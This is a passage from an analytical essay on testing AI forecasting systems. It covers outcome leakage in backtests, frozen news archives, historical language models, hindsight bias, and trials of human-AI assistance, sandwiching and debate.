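The control got worse by 0.03 without any leakage, so 0.03 of the audited model's change is probably due to the timing of the questions. The other 0.03 is the estimated effect of leakage. Adding it to the measured score gives a leakage-adjusted score of 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. The audited model would probably have scored this on the same past questions using only legitimate information.

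The control doesn't have to be as accurate as the audited model, but the timing of the questions has to affect both models equally once the tester has weighted the results to the same mix of questions. Zhang and Stadie measure a question's difficulty by the crowd's forecast at the time. If the control is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, its score will hardly change, and the tester will mistake the audited model's more recent knowledge for leakage. When Zhang and Stadie used GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model, as the control for one of the Qwen models, they estimated leakage at 0.055. With GPT-5, a better match, they found no significant leakage.

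They also tested their methods on leakage they had planted. They trained two copies of a model on the same text, including articles about past forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from the articles for one copy. A single article stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 articles by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. On questions for which they planted no article, the two copies scored about the same.

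A partial memory of the outcome can greatly improve a forecaster's score. Suppose that without this memory, a forecaster would give 40% to an event that then happens, for a squared error of 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09. If the forecast without the memory had been 90%, even a perfect memory could have improved the score by only 0.01. Leakage therefore helps most when the outcome is surprising. In the experiment with 64 articles per question, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

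The method based on a known cutoff found the planted leakage at the right date, but its estimate of 0.052 was more than double the true average improvement of 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model also learned to lean towards "no", which made it worse on questions after the cutoff. Because a jump at the cutoff can include side effects like this one, Zhang and Stadie advise against using the jump to correct a whole backtest score.

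Tests on real models showed little leakage. Four leading models showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs when compared with models from other companies, and in a separate comparison with GPT-5 as the control, none of five models showed significant leakage. The exception was GPT-5.5, which showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124) when compared with forecasts that related OpenAI models had made before the outcomes were known. That is some evidence of leakage, but there were only 60 questions on one side of the cutoff, and the comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller jump of 0.034 that was not significant.

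The results for the other models don't show that their backtests were free of leakage. In the comparisons with GPT-5, the tests could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model. FiveThirtyNine's lead over the crowd after its adjustment was 0.0018. Leakage far too small for these tests to detect could therefore determine whether a bot appears to beat the crowd. The methods also cover only what a model learned in training, so they don't rule out leaks through a search engine.

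### The best of a hundred methods

Finnveden proposes trying many ways of reasoning on past questions and keeping those that do best. Even without leakage, the top-scoring method will usually look better than it is, because selecting for high scores also selects for luck.

Suppose researchers try 100 variants of a prompt on the same 200 questions, and none of them is really better than the original. For each question, they subtract the variant's squared error from the original prompt's. These differences average zero in the long run, but they vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.10. The average over 200 questions then has a standard deviation of

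0.10 / √200 ≈ 0.0071

A single variant's measured improvement will usually be close to zero. But the highest of 100 independent results is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant will appear better by about 0.018 (2.5 × 0.0071). Anyone who tested that variant as if it were the only one would get a p-value of about 0.01 and might well report it as a real improvement. For comparison, *AI forecasting in 2026* puts the gap between superforecasters and GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions, at 0.02.

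| Variants tried | Best apparent gain on 200 questions | Best apparent gain on 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.007 |

These figures hold only if the variants' errors are independent. Variants of one prompt tend to make the same mistakes, so one is less likely to score much better than the others by chance. If the differences for any two variants have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 variants appears better by about 0.013 on 200 questions.

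The problem is worse when questions depend on each other. If one election decides the answers to fifty questions, they contain much less information than fifty unrelated ones, and a method can win by betting on the right candidate. Small tests are risky even when the questions are unrelated. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that, in a tournament with 50 questions, a forecaster with considerable random error would beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

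Choosing the variants that score best can also make leakage worse. If some variants happen to find more pages with hidden updates, they will score better, so researchers will keep them. On uncheckable questions, researchers would then be using a method whose main strength was finding leaked answers.

A prompt that does better than another in development can do worse on new questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an experiment in which an automated search produced a prompt for GPT-4.1 that beat the standard prompt when researchers scored both against the crowd's forecasts. In a live tournament in autumn 2025, the new prompt averaged 2.76 points per question over about 350 questions, while the standard prompt averaged 4.71. Luck in selecting the prompt may partly explain this. The review also lists other possible explanations, including that the crowd's forecasts were out of date, but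 nobody has tested which is right.

One safeguard is to hold some questions out. The researchers choose the best variant on the first 200 questions, then score only that variant on 200 others. In the example, its expected advantage falls from 0.018 to zero, because its luck on the first set doesn't carry over. This works properly only once, because if the researchers dislike the result, change the prompt and check again, they are selecting on the held-out questions too.

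Held-out questions from the same months as the other questions may depend on the same events. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing on several separate periods and varying both the date the system forecasts from and the dates the questions resolve. Holding questions out does not prevent leakage, since a model that has access to the outcomes will do well on both sets.

Pre-registration means writing down the questions, the scoring and the planned comparison before seeing the results. Metaculus did this when it compared ten professional forecasters with the best bots on 96 questions. Its method determined how many bots to combine into a team, which was nine in one quarter and one in the next. If Metaculus had chosen the team after seeing the outcomes, it could have picked whichever one supported the conclusion it wanted.

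Zhang and Stadie likewise chose GPT-5 as their control by a rule they had registered in advance. When they restricted the GPT-5.5 comparison to questions with similar horizons, the jump rose from 0.078 to 0.108. They recorded this restriction as a departure from their plan, so readers know to give the larger number less weight.

Pre-registration is weaker protection in a backtest than in a live test. The outcomes of the questions are already known, so researchers can try their methods privately and register only the one that worked.

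## Ways to keep the outcome out of the test

In a live test nobody knows the outcome yet, so it can't leak, but the tester has to wait for it. The other remedies let testers use past events and score the answers at once. Each blocks only some of the ways the outcome can leak, and most make the test less like the situation in which people will use the assistant.

| Remedy | What it keeps out | What can still get in | Main cost |
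|---|---|---|---|
| Live test | The outcome, by every route | Other people's forecasts | Waiting as long as the horizon |
| Frozen news archive | Updated pages and today's search rankings | What the model learned in training; hints in the questions | Less to read; newer models already know the answers |
| Model trained only on old text | Most outcomes the model could have learned in training | Misdated documents; later notes in old books | A much weaker model |
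| Telling a modern model to ignore what it knows | Nothing for certain | Everything it learned in training | Almost none |
| Obscure past questions for human participants | Most of what people remember | What the assistant remembers | Questions unlike those people want help with |

### Live tests and where AI stands now

ForecastBench, a live test from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses two types of question. The "market" questions come from sites where people bet or forecast, such as Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. A program writes the "dataset" questions by filling in templates with regularly updated data, such as share prices and records of armed conflict. The program collects new questions and outcomes every night, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results. About ten days after a developer submits a new AI system, a preliminary leaderboard ranks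 it on dataset questions alone. The system appears on the main leaderboard 50 days after submission.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading one, from Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters. The institute thinks market questions are the better test of human-like skill, because dataset questions mostly reward looking up figures and working out base rates, which language models do very well.

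The superforecasters in this comparison last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and it warns that this estimate gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients. But the institute agrees that the baseline needs replacing, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

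Good Judgment's other objection, that a system can do well by copying market prices, matters more for uncheckable questions, which often have no price to copy. On market questions, ForecastBench gives the AI the current price, and the institute had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis, therefore compared each forecaster on ForecastBench with the price it received. Of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

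A live test keeps out the outcome, but AI systems can still copy other people's judgement, in the form of a market price. Dataset questions have no market price to copy, and AI systems do at least as well as superforecasters on them, so copying can't explain all of their success.

The tournaments on Metaculus have a more recent human baseline. FutureEval runs the major AI models on forecasting questions with one standard prompt and holds tournaments for developers' own bots, with $175,000 a year in prizes. It compares both with human forecasters (Metaculus, 2026). Ten professionals answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. Wilson reports the average score per question of a team of the best bots against the professionals. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

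| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result, published on 1 December 2026, is close to a tie. However, a gap of 0.26 with a p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either side could really be ahead by about 6 points per question. The result also applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. When Metaculus ranked the bots and professionals individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

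A bot won the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other bots came second and fifth, Hindustan Times reported. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and at most a few thousand dollars on it. The contest gives the most points to whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest, so it probably suits bots, which can update every forecast every day. The human entrants are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Shortly before the result, de Neufville wrote in Telling the Future that recent tournament successes were "more like exhibition results" than strict comparisons.

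By November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* stated that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. For questions that resolve within a few months, there is good evidence that they equal the best humans but weaker evidence that they beat them, since human professionals were still very slightly ahead when both answered the same questions at the same time.

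None of these contests tests forecasts over many years. Asking more questions would not help, because even ten thousand questions about 2040 would not resolve until 2040. The systems also change too fast. The bot team went from 20 points behind to nearly level in about a year, so a score that took fourteen years to collect would describe a system long out of use. Such scores could still show whether a reasoning practice had worked, but they would come too late for a donor deciding about Intercept now.

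### Frozen news archives

A frozen archive is a collection of documents that nobody changes after a recorded date. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used one both to write forecasting questions and to give an AI documents to read. They chose a public archive that stores a copy of the world's news each month, and avoided search engines because of the updated pages and shifting rankings that Paleka and colleagues had found.

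OpenForesight is a training set of questions drawn from about 248,000 articles that five news outlets published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions from each article, with short answers such as a name or a place. A second model removed questions that the article did not clearly settle and kept the best one from each article. The same method was applied to a Guardian article from July 2025, which was not in the training set, and produced a question about who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July. The answer was Yulia Svyrydenko.

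Although the researchers had told the first model not to give away the answers, more than 40% of the selected training questions still contained the answer word for word. The second model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a simple text search removed the rest. About 52,000 questions remained from nearly 745,000 candidates.

For each question, the AI could read only articles published at least a month before the question resolved. A retrieval program searched a million archived articles and picked out the five most relevant passages. Even without the last month of articles, these passages improved accuracy by 9 to 18%, depending on the model.

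Chandak and colleagues also needed to be sure that the model hadn't learned the outcomes in training. They started from the Qwen3 models, whose developer had not published a knowledge cutoff, and the models gave inconsistent dates when asked. So the researchers relied on the models' April 2025 release date, since the released models couldn't contain later news. They trained on events up to that month and tested on events from May to August. The 302 test questions came from five outlets that they had not used for training.

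The answers were open-ended, so they adapted the Brier score. The model gives one answer and its confidence *q* that the answer is right:

score = 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right, and −*q*² if it is wrong

Higher scores are better. A right answer given with 60% confidence scores 0.84, and a wrong one scores −0.36. The trained model, OpenForecaster8B, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which is about fifteen times larger. It gave the right answer slightly less often than some of the larger models, so part of its advantage came from giving lower confidence to answers that were likely to be wrong.

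Leakage inflated scores and also harmed training. When the researchers trained a model on 30,000 of the original questions, with the leaked answers still in them, it became worse at forecasting. They suspect it learned to find the answer in the question, which doesn't help when the question contains no answer. Training on the same number of questions with the leaks removed improved the model.

Even a month's gap does not guarantee that the articles omit the outcome, because newspapers sometimes report events late. If a company chose a new chief executive in March and the question was based on a June article, an April article could contain the answer. For the test set, the researchers used an AI with web search to find the earliest date each question could have been settled, and dropped the questions settled too early. They did not do this for the training questions because of the cost.

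The program that picks the passages can also bring in later knowledge. It finds passages on similar subjects using an encoder, a model that turns text into numbers. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) points out that an encoder trained on later text could bias a backtest even if every document in the archive has the right date. In a backtest set in 2019, for instance, a modern encoder might put an article about an unknown virus in bats near the top of the results for a question about the world economy, which a researcher in 2019 would have been less likely to do.

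The biggest drawback is that the questions go out of date as newer models learn the answers. Chandak and colleagues expect this and offer their method as a way to keep making new questions. But the new questions will always be limited to the short period since the latest model's training data ended.

### Models trained only on old text

According to *Does Training on Future Data Pay* (2026), a credible backtest needs one cutoff for the information the model receives for each forecast and another for the data used to train it. Researchers can enforce the first cutoff by drawing that information from an archive. To enforce the second over long periods, they have to train a new model from scratch on text from before a chosen date.

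Most of the early work comes from finance, where a model that has memorised share prices can appear to predict them. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models with a different training cutoff for each year from 2013 to 2024, each trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). When asked about Claude Code, a programming tool released in 2025, a model trained only on data from before 2024 gave a made-up answer. Such an answer is unhelpful to a user, but a backtest requires the model to lack knowledge of later events. *NoLBERT* (2025) uses only documents from 1976 to 1995, leaving out older text as well because words change their meaning. For example, "running a program" once meant organising an event and later came to mean executing computer code.

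These models are small by current standards, so *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) treats its models' accuracy as a lower bound. If a weak model can predict an event without knowing the outcome, a stronger model with the same cutoff could presumably predict it at least as well. If the weak model fails, the event may have been unpredictable, or the model may not have been good enough.

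Two projects from 2026 go back much further. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library.

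Finnveden hoped for models like these because testers could score their long forecasts immediately. A tester could ask talkie about 1944, fourteen years ahead, in terms that made sense in 1930. They could vary the horizon from one year to ninety to see how quickly accuracy falls. They could also have the model answer with and without a practice, such as starting from base rates, to see whether it helps as much over fourteen years as over one. This would give direct evidence on the third premise, that what works on past questions also works on the target questions, though only for events in the twentieth century.

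### How old text picks up later knowledge

To exclude later text, developers of historical models mostly rely on publication dates in library catalogues, which can be wrong. Even a correctly dated book may contain later material. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026) gives the example of a 1925 book that received a new preface in a 1960 edition. Libraries also add stamps and catalogue numbers, and another historical model reproduced the words "Digitized by Google".

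Luo and colleagues used fixed rules to remove web addresses, library stamps, publishers' details and similar material. Levine and colleagues filtered the collection with a program they built to look for words and phrases too modern for a document's date. Some later information still got through. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several of his laws. It could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

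These leaks are especially bad for a test of foresight because they concern the largest surprises of the period. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, a leaked outcome improved the score most on the hardest questions. The leaks are also hard to find by questioning the model. According to The Decoder, when talkie was asked whether a second world war was coming, it said no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". That answer alone gave no sign that the model had read about the war.

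Older software for scanning the pages makes so many mistakes that a model trained on its output reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on text typed by people, using the same amount of computing. Basic cleaning of the scanned text raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts into the text.

Developers then have to teach the model to answer questions, usually with example conversations, and modern examples would bring back modern knowledge. For talkie, Levine and colleagues took examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias. But they also used one of Anthropic's Claude models to grade its answers, and after this training an earlier version of talkie wrote in bulleted lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. Every answer it learned from had to come from a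 document written before 1913 and use only words in that document, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Claude still wrote the first thousand instructions to go with those answers, and people checked them.

### Checking what an old model knows

Luo and colleagues tested for later knowledge with a list of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. They first measured how surprising each model found a short description of each event. A language model gives every piece of text a probability, and the less likely the text, the greater the surprise:

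surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / length of the text in bytes

If a description is 100 bytes long and the model gives it a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, the surprise is 120 bits, or 1.2 bits per byte. For historical models, surprise was higher for events after their cutoff dates. Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, showed about the same level of surprise for events from every period.

This shows that a cutoff had an effect on average, but it can miss a leak about a particular event. Surprise may also rise just because the descriptions use unfamiliar words, such as "television". So the researchers added a more direct check. They describe an event and ask the model to explain it and give the year, using only the 1,744 events that a modern model can explain and date correctly. A right answer about an event before the cutoff shows knowledge of history, and a right answer about a later one suggests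 a leak, though a model might occasionally guess the year.

Levine and colleagues ran a similar surprise test on talkie with nearly 5,000 events. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They present this as an early step towards measuring how forecasts get worse over longer horizons. But it is not yet a forecasting score, because a model can assign a low probability to the text describing an event and still give the event itself a sensible probability.

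### What an old model can do

The historical models are far behind current assistants. On a standard set of easy school science questions, TypewriterLM got 43% right and talkie 56%. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, got 51%, and the small modern model Qwen3-4B got 77%. Part of the gap comes from questions that would make no sense in 1930. Levine and colleagues trained a second model of the same design on modern web pages, and removing those questions roughly halved the gap between the two. The old and modern models did about equally well on basic language and arithmetic.

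Talkie can write a few very short computer programs after seeing examples, although its training text contains nothing about digital computers. It does less well at describing 2026, for which it predicts a Europe of a billion people, with railways across the continent and steamships that take ten days to get from London to New York.

A tester can't tell from such an answer whether fourteen-year or ninety-year forecasts are impossible or whether talkie is bad at forecasting. Tests of reasoning practices have the same problem. If using base rates doesn't help talkie over fourteen years, it may be because talkie can't find suitable past cases or do the arithmetic, and a current assistant might still benefit from the practice. Levine and colleagues said in April 2026 that they were training a larger model comparable to GPT-3, and that they could eventually collect over a trillion tokens of old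 text, enough to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT. That model would still fall well short of current forecasting systems, and the supply of old text is limited.

The choice of questions can also bring in hindsight. Someone writing questions today for a model trained only on text up to 1930 knows about the atomic bomb and is likely to ask about one. Asking suggests to the model that such a bomb is a serious possibility. It would be fairer to take questions from what people were already discussing in 1930, or to generate them by a fixed rule from statistics published at the time, much as ForecastBench does with current data.

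### Telling a modern model to ignore what it knows

Telling a current assistant to answer as if it were 1930 would be much cheaper, but it doesn't remove anything from the model. The "memory wipe" that commercial developers use for repeated backtests has the same problem if it clears only the bot's notes and search results, because the underlying model keeps what it learned in training.

Even if the model tries to follow the instruction, its answer is hard to interpret. Suppose a tester asks it to estimate, from the viewpoint of 1980, the chance that the Soviet Union will collapse by 1995. If it answers 30%, its knowledge of the collapse may have raised the estimate. If it answers 2%, it may be repeating what it has read about how few experts expected the collapse, or giving a low number to avoid appearing to cheat. Neither number reliably shows what the model would have estimated without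 knowing the outcome.

Some indirect evidence suggests that such instructions don't work well. Luo and colleagues decided against having a modern model imitate old language for their training examples, because its choice of words still shows modern habits even when it includes no modern facts. For Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked experts at the Forecasting Research Institute about a similar instruction, telling a forecasting AI to pretend that it expects very fast progress in AI. They said the AI just raises its estimates on every question about AI, without working out what else would follow. Pretending not to know about the Soviet collapse would be harder, because the model would have to undo the collapse's effects on everything else it knows about the 1990s.

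### People who already know what happened

Testers can train a model from scratch on old newspapers, but they can't do this with a person. People who lived through an election remember who won, and that knowledge changes what seems likely to them even when they try to set it aside. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome changes people's estimates of how likely it had been. He gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. One group read only the account. Four other groups were also told how the war ended, but each was given a different outcome, so three of the four groups received a false ending.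 People who read only the account gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. False endings had a similar effect. People told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome about 38%, compared with 21% among those who read only the account.

Fischhoff then asked other people who also knew the ending to answer as if they didn't. They still overestimated how likely they would have thought that ending was. People were largely unaware that knowing the ending affected their answers, so asking them to be careful is unlikely to prevent it.

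An effect of this size could be much larger than the benefit of an assistant. If the British did win, moving from 34% to 57% reduces the squared error from 0.44 to 0.18, a much larger improvement than the hypothetical gain of 0.09 from assistance in the earlier example. Assigning people at random to work with or without the assistant would spread the hindsight evenly between the groups, but the trial could still misestimate the gain. It could underestimate the gain because people who half remember the answer have less room to improve, or overestimate it if the assistant mentions a detail that reminds them of the answer.

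One remedy is to use obscure events, as Fischhoff did, since few people today know how a 1950s by-election or a minor border dispute turned out. But a language model may well have read about the event, so the assistant could tell the person the outcome. Removing names and dates makes this less likely, but it also removes details that a good forecaster would use. Such events are also probably obscure partly because little depended on them, whereas people usually want help with important questions.

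Testers can also ask participants what they already know and leave out those who recognise the event. This catches clear memories but not vague impressions, since people are mostly unaware of hindsight bias. It also changes who is in the trial. If a tester leaves out everyone who remembers how a trade dispute ended, the remaining participants will probably know less about trade, and an assistant may help them more than it would help an expert. It's better to ask before participants see the assistant's answer, because afterwards many will feel they knew it all along.

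The cleanest solution is a live trial like the one by Schoenegger and colleagues, but testers then have to wait for the outcomes. A better version of talkie would not remove that wait. It could make a fourteen-year forecast from 1930 with no information about the Second World War, but anyone working with it would know about the war.

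## Whether the assistant makes people more accurate

The second premise is that people become more accurate because of the assistant's reasoning. A trial can show that people did better with an assistant, but if they just copied its answers, the trial adds little to what the assistant's own score already showed.

### One careful assistant and one biased one

The 991 people in the trial by Schoenegger and colleagues made their forecasts on 21 November 2023, more than five weeks before the answers came out. They forecast six numbers, including how many roubles a dollar would buy at the end of December and Bitcoin's hash rate, which measures the computing power behind the currency.

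The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. Two used GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time. The researchers instructed one of these to forecast like a superforecaster, by starting from the base rate in similar past cases and adjusting for what was different this time. They instructed the other to neglect base rates and be overconfident. They gave the control group a weaker chatbot, which used DaVinci-003 and was instructed not to forecast, so that people in this group would put similar effort into the questions.

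Schoenegger and colleagues measured a forecast's error as its distance from the true number, divided by the control group's standard deviation on that question. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the careful assistant and 0.64 with the biased one. In the 2025 published version, they reported gains of 24% and 28%, while in their first version they reported 23% across both assistants. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant.

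The researchers also had the two assistants answer the questions on their own. The table shows how far the assistants' forecasts were above or below the truth, next to the average error of the people in each group.

| Question | Careful assistant alone | Biased assistant alone | People, control | People, careful assistant | People, biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
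| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The careful assistant came closer to the truth than the biased one on all six questions, but on three of them, people using the biased assistant did better than people using the careful one. Someone who had tested only the assistants would have expected the careful one to help more on every question.

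### Why the biased assistant helped too

The biased assistant's group did better because of the question about the hash rate. Many people in the other two groups guessed far too low, perhaps because they confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin. The median forecast in the biased assistant's group was about 100,000 times higher and closer to the correct answer.

Without that question, the careful assistant improved accuracy by 43% and the biased one by 28% in the first version of the paper, and by 41% and 29% in the published version. These figures fit the idea that better reasoning helps people more, but the researchers decided to remove the question only after seeing the results. They ask for a replication before anyone relies on the comparison.

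Even on the other five questions, an assistant told to reason badly made people a good deal more accurate. One likely reason is that the instructions changed the assistant's reasoning but not its knowledge. Most people have little idea how many commercial flights operate on a given day, so an estimate that is 46% too high may be much better than their own guess. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model makes people think harder. The trial can't separate these explanations, because the control group had neither the numbers nor the capable model.

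A trial with more groups could separate the effect of the assistant's probability from the effect of its reasons. Suppose, with invented Brier scores (lower is better), that people score 0.20 alone and 0.15 with the full assistant. A third group sees only the assistant's probability and also scores 0.15, and a fourth sees only its reasons and scores 0.20. The full assistant improves scores by 0.05, but the reasons add nothing to that gain. If the fourth group had scored 0.16, the reasons alone would have been enough for most of the gain. The fourth group's result matters most for uncheckable questions, because users can't confirm that the probability is accurate enough to copy.

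The biased assistant also seems to have pushed its users' errors in the same direction. Leaving out the hash rate question, it reduced the average person's error from 0.67 to 0.47, but the error of the group's median forecast rose from 0.15 to 0.28. The control group's errors were larger but went in different directions, so they mostly cancelled out in the median. With all six questions included, the biased assistant's group had the best median, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion. If the pattern is real, a donor who asks five advisers about Intercept would learn less from their agreement if all five had used the same assistant.

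There seems to be no replication with a model from 2025 or 2026. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for signs that AI systems' forecasting biases had spread to human forecasters on Metaculus and found none, but it compared existing forecasts and did not give anyone an assistant. It recommends an experiment that gives some forecasters AI assistance and others none.

The result could easily differ today because current AI forecasters are much more accurate than GPT-4-Turbo. People would gain more by copying them and have less to add. Schoenegger and colleagues compare this to chess, where a human partner meaningfully improved a computer's play for only about ten years.

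### Non-experts, experts and a model in between

Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is a way to test assisted people without waiting for outcomes. Non-experts work with a model on questions they can't answer well themselves, and experts know the right answers. The model's ability lies between that of the two groups. Because the non-experts can't look up the answers, they are in roughly the position of someone with an uncheckable question, but the tester can score them the same day.

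Sam Bowman and colleagues tested this in 2022 with hard factual questions and questions about long texts. People who talked to a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues thought cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts had helped.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggest a simpler explanation. On the factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants could have done well just by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's.

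An invented example shows how much this rule can raise accuracy. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest, which gives 47.5% accuracy alone. The model gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. By following the rule, the person gets all of the first 30% right and 70% of the rest, for a total of 79%. That is better than either the person or the model alone, and the person gets there without evaluating any arguments.

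The advantage disappears if the model already correctly answers every question the person does. It then gets the person's 30% right plus another 40%, so the two together score 70%, the same as the model alone. On a question about 2040, the person has no known answer to contribute.

Accuracy can also improve for reasons unrelated to judgement. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a trial in which people reviewed court cases with or without an AI assistant, with reference decisions available for comparison. Participants had ten minutes per case to decide whether it met a list of legal requirements. If time ran out, the software marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied. Under that rule, helping people read faster would change their measured accuracy even if the assistant had no effect on how well they weighed the evidence.

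### Debate and consultancy

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. The hope is that true answers are easier to defend when an opponent can point out mistakes. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single answer and the judge may question the AI. They typically make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it gets 50% of the questions right.

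Early results were encouraging when the debaters had information the judge lacked. In a 2023 trial by Julian Michael and colleagues, the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that more persuasive AI debaters improved judges' accuracy, while stronger consultants reduced it because judges agreed with them more often. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate without hidden text in 2024, using weaker language models as judges, it did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews these trials.

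The hidden text matters because a debater can quote the decisive passage to the judge as evidence. No such passage exists for a question about 2040, so Kenton and colleagues' condition without the text is the closer comparison.

Carro and colleagues ran a new trial without a hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners. Judges chose between two statements, read the debate, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Initial accuracy was below 50% partly because about half the judges held a false belief about the technology in general. With a consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

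Some judges in that trial read a debate on one statement and then answered a question on a related one. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the result doesn't support Carro and colleagues' claim that the benefit transfers to related subtopics. A larger trial might still find a modest effect. If a debate about supersonic airliners doesn't help people with the next question about supersonic airliners, it is unlikely to help them with a question about colds in 2040.

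When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite significant. Testers therefore can't assume that AI judges, which are cheap and fast, will respond as people would. More capable debaters may also be harder to judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games, including debate, in which the overseer's success rate fell in every game as the system being overseen got stronger.

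### Doing better than simply believing the assistant

Unlike a consultant that is wrong half the time, a good assistant is usually right, so people can do well just by believing it. A method that requires more of them should do better than that. Recchia and colleagues tested this in two studies.

In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, a version of GPT-3.5, initially got exactly three of each person's four right. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Talking to it raised their accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but they would have got 75% by copying its initial answers.

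Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but the overall improvement was not significant. Their Brier scores were slightly worse, probably because the other half trusted the model more and it was right three times out of four. On past questions, people can get better Brier scores by deferring to a good assistant. If the assistant is less reliable on questions nobody can check yet, the more sceptical group may do better on those.

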